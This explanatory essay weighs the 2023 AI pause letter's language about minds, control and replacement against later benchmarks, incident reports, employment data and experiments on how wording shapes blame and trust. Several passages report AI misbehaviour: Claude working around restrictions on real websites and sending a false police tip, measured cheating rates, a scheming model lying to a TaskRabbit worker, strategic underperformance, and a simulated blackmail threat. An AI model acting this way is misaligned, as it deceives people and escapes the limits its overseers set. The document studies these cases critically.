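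They then ran every question six times on each model. If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four runs picked at random are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a group gives the chance that all sixteen answers are correct.

This is a strict standard. A model that gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six has an accuracy of 23/24, or about 96%, on a single try, but its score for the group is only 5/15, or 33%.

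| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were random, it would answer only about 70% correctly on all sixteen tries. It does better because it tends to get the same few questions wrong every time. Across all 18 models tested, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right. This is also relevant to the word "outnumber", because running more copies of a model doesn't help with questions that every copy gets wrong.

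The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Individual people, working with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right, but Kelly and colleagues never asked any one person the same question sixteen times. People and models mostly fail at different things. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always solved it. Models struggled to count objects and read text in images, and visual mistakes account for 73% of their wrong answers.

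*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much wider gap on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Companies have since released stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed.

These failures are weak evidence about whether AI could outsmart people in fields where it is strong. Deep Blue could not count coffee mugs either, but it beat the world chess champion. The failures matter more for a system carrying out a long plan in the physical world, where one misread picture might ruin every later step. They also support the 2023 argument about exams, because they show that a model can do very well on hard tests and still fail easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about how to measure AI have held up better than the suggestion that the letter overstated AI's strength.

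But the letter's question was whether AI systems might outsmart humans, and proving a theorem or solving a problem about a picture of mugs doesn't involve an opponent who is trying to stop the system.

### "Loss of control"

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes some cases that involved human opposition. During tests and the company's own use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in one case sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

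A restriction is someone's attempt to prevent something, so getting past one is a small case of outsmarting people in the sense the letter's argument requires. The system also adapted in the way Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent, since it changed its approach when the first one was blocked.

In these incidents, the model did something unwanted in the course of its work. This fits fairly well with the letter's complaint that even the creators of AI systems cannot "reliably control" them. The incidents are neither the existential risk that Narayanan and Kapoor called speculative in 2023 nor the attacks on chatbots that they called real.

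The actions give very little support to the letter's larger phrase, "loss of control of our civilization". Anthropic noticed them, published an account of them and cut off the access, which suggests that it was still in control. Small failures may come before large ones, as a defender of the letter could argue, but a list of minor failures doesn't show how large a future one would be.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, has measured how often AI systems cheat. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which covers 25 test scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

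The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and the two Google models have very different rates. The rates therefore seem to depend a lot on how a company builds a particular model, which supports the critics who want to talk about companies. If powerful AI simply behaved this way, one would expect the rates to be closer together, and would not expect a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra to have the lowest. The figures are less reassuring about control, because even a rate of 0.8% means a large number of incidents for a product with millions of users.

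### Chimpanzees, actors and intentions

Words such as "cheated" already suggest that a system knows a rule and decides to break it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make the most careful case against reading so much into a model's behaviour. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and they examine research on "scheming", which means an AI system secretly pursuing goals that people don't want it to have.

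They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which her trainers took as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim's signs. He also found a simpler explanation for them, that Nim may have just kept signing until he got what he wanted. Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumbled, sixteen-sign demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

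Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in research on scheming.

- Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, such as GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker.
- Many studies lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and reported that it underperformed strategically, but a program that simply follows instructions would do the same.
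- Nobody has settled what would count as scheming. A model with orders both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in just the same way without frightening anyone.
- Researchers describe the results in language that the evidence doesn't support. One paper on chess counted unexpected moves as hacking, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have played badly.

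They also compare a language model to a skilled actor. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that the actor wants to hurt people, and it doesn't predict what the actor will do after leaving the theatre.

Evidence from 2026 answers some of this criticism. Summerfield and colleagues asked for rates instead of anecdotes, and Gray Swan has published rates, although what they mean still depends on what its testers count as cheating. Some of Claude's unintended actions took place in Anthropic's ordinary use of the model, so a dramatic test scenario can't explain all of them. The comparison with an actor also works less well here, because Claude was working on real websites, where its actions could have real effects.

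The objection about intentions is still strong, though. Claude had a task in each case, and a model that works around a restriction may be following one instruction too eagerly and another not closely enough. Neither this behaviour nor the letter's wording requires a secret purpose, let alone the will to survive that Harari described at Davos. Summerfield and colleagues therefore weaken Harari's version of the case more than they weaken the claim that AI systems might outsmart people.

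They do not claim to have disproved the danger. They accept that AI agents already form intermediate aims nobody gave them, such as downloading software to finish a coding task. They also grant that their comparison with chimpanzees breaks down in one respect, because AI systems improve quickly and chimpanzees did not. They write that the first "non-human agent" to master natural language was an AI system, not an ape. Even critics of mentalistic language, then, seem comfortable with a phrase close to the letter's "nonhuman minds" and with the claim that an AI system has mastered language, which Bender rejects.

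### "Obsolete" and "replace"

"Replace us" could mean replacing humanity, in which case it hasn't happened and there is little to measure. It could also mean, more mildly, that employers are using AI in place of staff, which can be tested against employment figures.

Researchers find the clearest signs of this among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Much of the effect may therefore come from employers hiring fewer applicants rather than replacing existing workers.

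One would expect chatbots to do the most damage to jobs in call centres. Revelio Labs (2026), which analyses workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on were not obsolete, since they found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, though usually for less pay.

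"Us" is also the wrong word for the people in these studies, because the losses fall on young applicants and call-centre workers, while their employers presumably save money. Bender and Hanna's 2023 account, in which employers use software to cut their wage bills, fits the evidence better than the letter's clause about minds. Narayanan and Kapoor called it speculative to say that language models would make all jobs obsolete, and it still is. Of the letter's language about minds and machines, only "loss of control of our civilization" has gained less support since 2023 than "obsolete" and "replace".

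### Narayanan and Kapoor's later position

The best models went from about 5% to nearly 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in fourteen months, while the world's call centres lost about a twentieth of their staff in nearly three years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) explain such differences. They think that how fast society is transformed depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks.

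In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor accused the pause letter of drawing attention away from present harms. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to visions of the future that treat it as "akin to a separate species". This was largely the earlier complaint about nonhuman minds, but their focus has changed considerably. Five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) announced that they would write less about AI's present-day effects and more about its medium-term future. They also dropped the name AI Snake Oil from their newsletter.

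In 2023 they dismissed talk of human-level AI as "fever dreams". By November 2026 they were calling advanced AI transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly. They also said they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, the first step in Tegmark's argument for how superintelligence might arise.

They still expect powerful models to be widely available, so they still doubt that restricting access can be the main defence. They also find it surprising that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its chief executives' view that superintelligence will overpower every institution in its way. This criticism is a milder version of the charge of criti-hype, and it no longer depends on claiming that the technology is weak.

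Their remaining argument about capability is that a "growing chasm" separates tasks where success is easy to check from open-ended ones. The proofs of autumn 2026 are consistent with this, since few things are easier to check than a proof in Lean. Kapoor and colleagues also had AI agents produce research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is good evidence that the agents they tested could not yet do open-ended AI research, but weaker evidence about what AI systems "might eventually" do. The researchers plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with improved models.

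In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. The letter's question about nonhuman minds is mostly about direction. In 2023 many of the letter's critics denied that AI was heading that way at all. Kapoor and colleagues now accept much of the direction but dispute the speed, which the letter's "eventually" leaves open.

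Other critics argue that the language misleads readers, a claim that doesn't depend on what AI can do and that no proof or test score can settle. Sinha (2026) wrote *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* during a new wave of alarm that followed a security incident and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Sinha counts roughly one such wave a year since the "infamous" pause letter, and argues that talk of rogue synthetic minds distorts people's understanding and misdirects their concern.

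## Whether the wording changes what readers believe

Sinha and the other critics assume that people who read about "nonhuman minds" form different beliefs from people who read about "AI systems". If they don't, the phrase may still be inaccurate, but it does little to distract the public or hide the companies' role. Both sides used to argue about this with anecdotes, but researchers have since run several experiments, most of which found that wording alone had little or no effect.

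There was good reason to expect the wording to affect what readers believe. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe an earlier experiment in which people read about Mrs Smith, who starts a fire while reaching for a napkin. One version said "she toppled the candle", and the other said "the candle toppled". Readers of the first version blamed Mrs Smith more and held her liable for more money, although both versions described the same accident. Another team later repeated the experiment with the same result. Critics of the pause letter similarly argue that saying AI might "replace us" draws blame away from AI companies.

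### The most direct test

Hou and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States between January and May 2026, seeking readers with no training in computer science. They excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815. Each person answered one set of questions before reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and a second set afterwards.

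Most participants read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Some read an anthropomorphic version and others a plain version with the same content. For example, the anthropomorphic version says that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version mentions only "the mechanisms behind them".

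The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. Hou and colleagues then compared how much the two versions changed people's answers.

Hou and colleagues report the comparison as Bayes factors, which measure how many times as likely the results are under one hypothesis as under another. A Bayes factor of 7 for "no effect" means the answers were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made some. They follow a convention in which a factor between one third and 3 is inconclusive, above 3 is moderate evidence, and above 10 is strong evidence.

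The table gives the factors in favour of no effect for eight of their thirteen outcomes.

| Outcome | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| Responsibility of the AI itself | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| Responsibility of the user | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 |
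| Replacement of workers (six questions combined) | 3.28 | 8.76 | 9.17 |
| Whether AI will match human teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| Overall effect on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |

With both technologies pooled, the results favoured no effect on every outcome except the one about teachers. This counts against the broad claim that anthropomorphic descriptions distort how the public sees AI, at least after a single reading.

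It is less decisive about the pause letter. The letter warned of a loss of control, and its critics say such wording shifts blame to the machine, so the first two rows are the most relevant. Both results are inconclusive for language models, the technology that prompted the letter.

The pooled figures look firmer partly because small effects in opposite directions cancelled out. Agreement with the statements about losing control fell by 0.29 points among people who read the anthropomorphic text on language models, and by 0.41 among those who read the plain one. For recommendation systems, the falls were 0.75 and 0.69. The anthropomorphic text left people slightly more worried about language models, and slightly less worried about recommendation systems, than the plain text did. The test of whether wording works differently for the two technologies was also inconclusive, so it is unclear whether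 pooling them is fair.

The 0.12-point gap for language models, on a scale four points wide, is roughly 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). With only 337 readers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to nearly 0.4 standard deviations, which would be large enough to matter.

The topic of the text affected agreement more than its wording did. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points on average among people who read about language models and by about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. That gap is three times the gap between readers of the two versions of the language-model text.

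Agreement fell in every group because Hou and colleagues used stronger statements the second time. Before reading, people considered whether it might become harder to override AI systems, and afterwards whether humans might be unable to turn them off. The versions can still be compared because everyone saw the same statements. A more serious problem is that Hou and colleagues told everyone, in the first set of these questions, to consider only the AI system's behaviour and ignore its developers' intentions and decisions. Even people about to read the plain text therefore started by thinking about AI in agent-centred terms.

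### Texts that warned of catastrophe

A fifth group of 97 people read three articles about the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on a simulated test in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that one reading session could change anybody's mind.

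The wording could change what readers believe. After people read the warnings in Hou and colleagues' study, their average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their average confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The Bayes factors for these changes were about 147,000 and 37. The study compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. As a rough check, both averages rose slightly in all four neutral groups, so the warnings probably had a larger effect than the raw falls suggest.

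Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This is plausible, but they left the warning articles unedited, so people who read them got frightening content and agent-centred language together. Wording might matter only when the subject is danger. Somebody who has just read about a blackmail threat has more reason to imagine a hostile mind than somebody who has read how a language model processes a sentence. A version of the same warnings without agent-centred language would have tested this.

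The warnings made people gloomier about AI but not noticeably more lenient towards its makers. There was moderate evidence that people held developers (3.27) and users (4.83) just as responsible after reading the warnings, although they judged different stories before and after.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers start using anthropomorphic language themselves. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the anthropomorphic phrases. They report "strong evidence" that the count rose among people who read the warnings, with a Bayes factor of 2.671. That is inconclusive by the scale in their appendix, and in the next paragraph they describe a slightly larger factor, 2.893, as weak evidence. The figure may be a misprint, but readers can't check because the appendix tables don't include it. The second picture was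 also different from the first, which could account for some of the rise.

The writing task gave a clearer result for the neutral texts on language models. The Bayes factor was about 18 in favour of no difference between the two versions, which is strong evidence that reading one anthropomorphic text does not make people write anthropomorphically.

### Who gets the blame

An older experiment did find that the way AI is described affects whom people hold responsible. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested how people assign credit and blame for such works. The study was prompted by a 2018 sale at the auction house Christie's, which promoted a portrait as the work of an algorithm and sold it for $432,500. The money went to a Paris art collective, and none went to the programmer whose code the collective had apparently reused.

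In their second study, Epstein and colleagues had about 320 people recruited online read a story about AI art. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist that acted for itself. People who read the second version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They also gave the technologist a larger share and the artist a smaller one when asked to divide $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans.

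This supports the critics' view that descriptions matter, but not their view of who benefits. Readers held the user less responsible and the developer more responsible, whereas critics expect agent-centred language to protect the developer. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that their two versions differed in what the AI did as well as in the language. A reader who learns that an AI worked independently may reasonably judge the humans differently because of that fact.

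Petersen and Almor came closer to testing grammar alone. They used a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommends a dangerous cure for the common cold, after which several people go to hospital and one dies. In the agent version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, a tech company called Health A.I. more often acts, and the recommendation is described in the passive voice as generated by the chatbot. The final sample of 122 students at the University of South Carolina rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

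Petersen and Almor conclude that the agent version made people hold the company less responsible, and that it made people with little experience of AI hold the AI more responsible. The averages don't show this. The company scored 72 in the agent version and 69 in the instrument version, and the AI scored 50 and 49. The conclusions come from statistical models that also account for each person's experience with AI. Such models are sensible here because many people answered exactly 0, 50 or 100, which makes averages uninformative. But the coefficient for wording is negative in both models, and Petersen and Almor interpret it as less responsibility for the company in one and more responsibility for the AI in the other. If both models code the two versions the same way, those interpretations can't both be right. The finding about companies therefore needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

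The next table compares the three experiments on one scale, showing in standard deviations how much more responsibility readers assigned to each party when the text presented AI as an agent or in human terms. The figures are calculated from the published averages and test statistics.

| Experiment | The AI | Its developer | Its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | +0.29 | +0.36 | −0.39 |
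| Petersen and Almor | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Hou and colleagues (language models) | +0.12 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

The margin of error is about ±0.2 for the first and third rows and about ±0.35 for the second. The results therefore contradict each other less than they appear to, and all three are compatible with a small shift of blame from users to AI systems. None of the averages shows developers losing responsibility.

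#### What the AI did

The most recent blame experiments changed the AI's behaviour and not the wording. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate blame from 0 to 100. One of the studies had about 160 participants.

| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
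|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides for itself to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |

Blame for the AI rose by 27 points when it chose the method, far more than after any change of wording, but did not rise further when it also chose the goal. People still treated the AI differently from a person. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack, the human's blame was 94.

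Another of their studies, again with about 160 people, added the AI's developer to the story. People gave the developer about 78 points of blame when the user had ordered the hacking and 82 when the AI had chosen it, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because the developer ignored its safety tests in one story and never ran them in the other. Still, people did not blame the developer less when the AI acted more independently. Adding the developer mainly reduced the blame on the user and left the AI's share largely unchanged.

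In all these experiments, the researchers asked about each party by name. Petersen and Almor even ended both versions of their story with families preparing to sue the company. Critics object that "replace us" gives readers no company to think of. People who blame a developer when a questionnaire mentions one might not have thought of the developer otherwise.

### Trust

Critics of anthropomorphic language also worry that it makes people trust AI too much. This is a side issue for the pause letter, since a warning that AI might replace us is unlikely to make readers trust it more. But if wording changes how people see a machine, it should also change how much they trust it.

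*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* reports a survey of 954 people, conducted in two rounds. The researchers invented sixteen products and presented them in pairs of the same type, describing one in anthropomorphic language and the other in plain language. When asked which product they would trust more for their own use, people chose the one described anthropomorphically 51% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. This is some evidence against a general effect, and one of the four researchers who produced it, Bender, is a leading critic of the pause letter.

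There were exceptions, which seemed to depend on the product. For drones and self-driving vehicles, people chose the descriptions that presented the AI as an agent 47% of the time, compared with 55% for personal assistants and recommendation systems. People may like initiative more in an assistant than in a drone.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 participants guidelines for AI in cars that differed in little more than whether they called the AI "trustworthy" or "reliable". Participants then judged three stories. The label made no significant difference to how much they blamed the AI, with averages of 3.50 and 3.52 on a five-point scale. However, when asked whether such systems "care about our well-being", the "trustworthy" group had about 1.6 times the odds of giving a more favourable answer. That group's guidelines had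 also said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so the label alone may not explain the difference. The experiment suggests that people can come to see a machine as more caring without changing how much they blame it.

### Why the results differ

The largest effects came from studies that changed what the AI did in the story, as Carro and Lagnado did and Epstein and colleagues probably did. When researchers changed only the words used to describe the same events, the effects were small or uncertain. A defender of the letter can say that readers respond to claims rather than verbs. A critic can reply that "outsmart" and "replace" are claims about what AI will do by itself, and that readers respond strongly to such claims.

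The experiments also differ in what people judged. People who read about Mrs Smith, Dr. A.I. or the AI artist judged the case they had just read about. Hou and colleagues had people read general articles and then judge unrelated incidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Most descriptions of these incidents began with a person or business that "uses" an AI system. Everyone saw this tool language whichever articles they had read, so any effect of the articles had to persist despite it.

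Experience with AI may matter too. Petersen and Almor mention two studies of a factory robot that the researchers described either as "Paul", who waits patiently during the lunch break, or by its model number. Factory workers found "Paul" more human-like, but technology students did not. Almost nine in ten of Hou and colleagues' participants had used a chatbot, and an article is unlikely to change their picture of one much. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. A journalist's choice of verbs may have little effect on someone who already gets that impression from ChatGPT every day.

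### Distraction from present harms

Others soon joined Narayanan and Kapoor in complaining that long-term worries distract from present harms. The essay *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The experiments took place in the United States, except for half of the second sample, which was British. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those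 outcomes were and how much they would matter.

As one would expect, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics are right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
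|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the figure of −0.42 fits the critics' prediction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Of the positive figures, only the first was clearly significant after the same correction. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

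Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public care less about bias or misinformation. They don't fully answer the argument that public attention is limited, because respondents could rate every risk at nine out of ten. The headlines also differed in topic, so the results can't separate the effect of words like "minds" from the effect of the danger itself.

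### An experiment on the letter's own sentence

None of these researchers tested the sentence in the pause letter that started the argument. The edited texts in Hou and colleagues' experiment explained how existing products work, whereas the pause letter asked what future systems might do to us. The letter was also an appeal signed by famous people, and its readers might have seen the phrase "nonhuman minds" again in dozens of news reports. None of the researchers reported whether participants pictured the Terminator, the effect that Narayanan and Kapoor had described.

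A suitable experiment would use four versions of the letter's own passage, combining either "minds" or "systems" with either the AI or the companies that build it as the subject of the verbs. This would test the complaint about anthropomorphism separately from the complaint that the letter leaves people out. Naming companies adds information as well as changing the grammar, so half the readers of each version should also see the letter's later sentence about "unelected tech leaders". If that sentence cancels the effect of leaving out the companies, the people who quoted the letter without it are more at fault than the letter's writers.

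The order of the questions would matter, so the researchers should ask readers to say in their own words what could go wrong and who would be to blame before showing them any list that mentions developers. They could then ask readers to choose between halting research and making companies liable for harm, and to divide a fixed budget between present and future risks, which would force the trade-off that Hoes and Gilardi left out. Asking again a few weeks later, after some readers had seen the phrase several more times, would show whether repetition matters.

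Such an experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between readers of "minds" and readers of "systems". That is more than nine times as many as read about language models in either version of Hou and colleagues' neutral texts. Hoes and Gilardi recruited over three times as many people as this experiment would need, so a sample of this size is feasible. But it is too late to test the readers of March 2023, many of whom had never used a chatbot when they first read about nonhuman minds.

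## Whether the wording lets companies escape responsibility

When people in an experiment give an AI system 74 points of blame, their answers have no legal or financial consequences. Judges, legislators and police forces decide what happens to a company after a real incident, and they may not reason like survey participants. If agent-centred language helps companies escape responsibility, rulings, laws and official statements should show signs of it.

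### From a description to an excuse

Well before the pause letter, DeepMind researchers warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) that people who attribute intent, agency and identity to a chatbot may cause the accountability shift that Bender later described. The pause letter cites the paper in its first footnote, and Zac Kenton, one of the paper's authors, signed the letter.

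Weidinger and colleagues classed the dangers of humanlike chatbots as anticipated rather than observed, and said researchers still had to establish how likely these dangers were. They also excluded risks that depend on superintelligence, so they were not writing about the kind of system the letter describes.

Lazar and colleagues raised a related worry on the day the extinction statement appeared. They wrote that the phrase "risks from AI" is ambiguous but "implies an autonomous rogue agent". They argued that a "rogue human" with an AI system's help could do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They also thought that the industry leaders who signed were the people best placed to use AI to gain power and wealth, and that the rules those leaders proposed for rogue systems would strengthen their position. They compared the leaders to people who want to profit from bringing fire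 and also be trusted as firefighters.

Together, the two arguments run roughly as follows.

1. A writer describes an AI system as the one that acts.
2. Readers come to see the system as something that can be responsible.
3. When it does harm, they blame the system more and its makers less.
4. Courts, customers and legislators then demand less of the makers.
5. The makers help to write rules against rogue machines, and these rules leave them more powerful than before.

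The third step assumes that blame is a fixed quantity, so any blame placed on the machine reduces its makers' share. The experiments gave little support to this, and the law doesn't have to work this way either. *AB 316* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a rule called joint and several liability. Where it applies, an injured person can recover full damages from any one of the responsible parties, even if others share the fault.

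This objection doesn't apply to Lazar and colleagues' worry, which doesn't depend on anyone excusing a company. Legislators could hold AI companies fully responsible for past harm and still write new rules that address the wrong danger.

### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that seems to be an agent's doing but that nobody answers for. Suppose an AI system managing someone's savings loses them on an investment that no one told it to make. The owner did not choose the investment, the developer did not foresee it, and fining the system would be pointless.

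In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue that many of these responsibility gaps are only apparent. They borrow the philosopher Sven Nyholm's example of an adult who gets a child to rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult supervises and would step in if necessary, so the adult bears most or all of the responsibility.

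Clatterbuck and colleagues use the example of a bank robbery to separate several meanings of "responsible". A driver who has a seizure and crashes into the bank has caused damage without intending anything. A child who thinks the robbery is a game intends to take part but doesn't know its purpose. A slightly older child may know that the purpose is to get money but not understand why the robbery is wrong. Only someone who understands why it is wrong is fully accountable. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that AI systems are much closer to full accountability than the driver is, which leaves users and developers accountable.

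They use two crashes from 2016 to show how they would divide responsibility. A Tesla in its self-driving mode hit a truck that its sensors had failed to detect, and a self-driving Google car hit a bus after its software wrongly predicted that the bus would give way. If Tesla had told the driver to supervise the car and be ready to take over, it makes sense to hold the driver accountable. Google's own staff monitored its car, and if the passenger had no way to intervene, Google was at least partly responsible. The company accepted "some responsibility".

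Both cars were driving themselves, so a journalist could have called either of them an agent. They differed in who had the job of supervising, which a developer can change through the product's design and instructions. Companies can therefore move responsibility onto their customers regardless of the language used to describe the product. The paper's conclusion that developers share responsibility is a little more persuasive because OpenAI funded the work.

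Some gaps in responsibility could still be real. Negligence depends on whether a defendant created an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. If an AI system finds its own method for doing a task and hurts someone in a way that no one could have predicted, the victim may be unable to sue anyone successfully. Agent-centred language would not have caused that gap and might describe it fairly well.

### What the two documents ask of companies

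The pause letter demanded a good deal of AI companies. The only one it names in the main text is OpenAI, and it quotes the company's statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems. The letter replies, "We agree. That point is now." It called for a public and verifiable pause, and for laboratories to adopt safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In criminal trials the prosecution has to meet that standard, but here the developers would have to meet it.

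The Future of Life Institute also asked governments for measures including new AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and "liability for AI-caused harm". Critics expect wording that presents AI as the source of harm to make it harder to hold anybody liable, but this last phrase presents AI as the source and also calls for liability. Somebody would have to pay for the harm, and although this could hardly be the AI, the Institute did not specify who it would be.

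A sceptic could still object that the laboratories would help write the protocols that auditors then held them to, which is close to the arrangement Lazar and colleagues had in mind when they wrote about firefighters. But a person who read the whole letter, including its objection to "unelected tech leaders", would not conclude that companies had no duties, although someone who read only its question about nonhuman minds might.

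The extinction statement makes no such demands and names no actor, so the head of an AI company could sign it without changing anything. Lazar and colleagues pointed out that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. The complaint that the wording leaves out the responsible people therefore applies much more to the extinction statement than to the pause letter.

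Weidinger and colleagues worry that attributing intent and agency to AI systems can shift accountability away from developers. This concern applies more obviously to the pause letter, which describes minds that might outsmart and replace us.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to find out about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's answer, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week. In emails over the next few months, Air Canada admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" but refused to pay, because its policy, on a page linked in the answer, ruled out applications after the journey.

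Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

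Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. None of these requirements depends on what a chatbot is. Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He also described the software as the actor, writing that the chatbot "suggested" Moffatt could apply later, but still held the company responsible.

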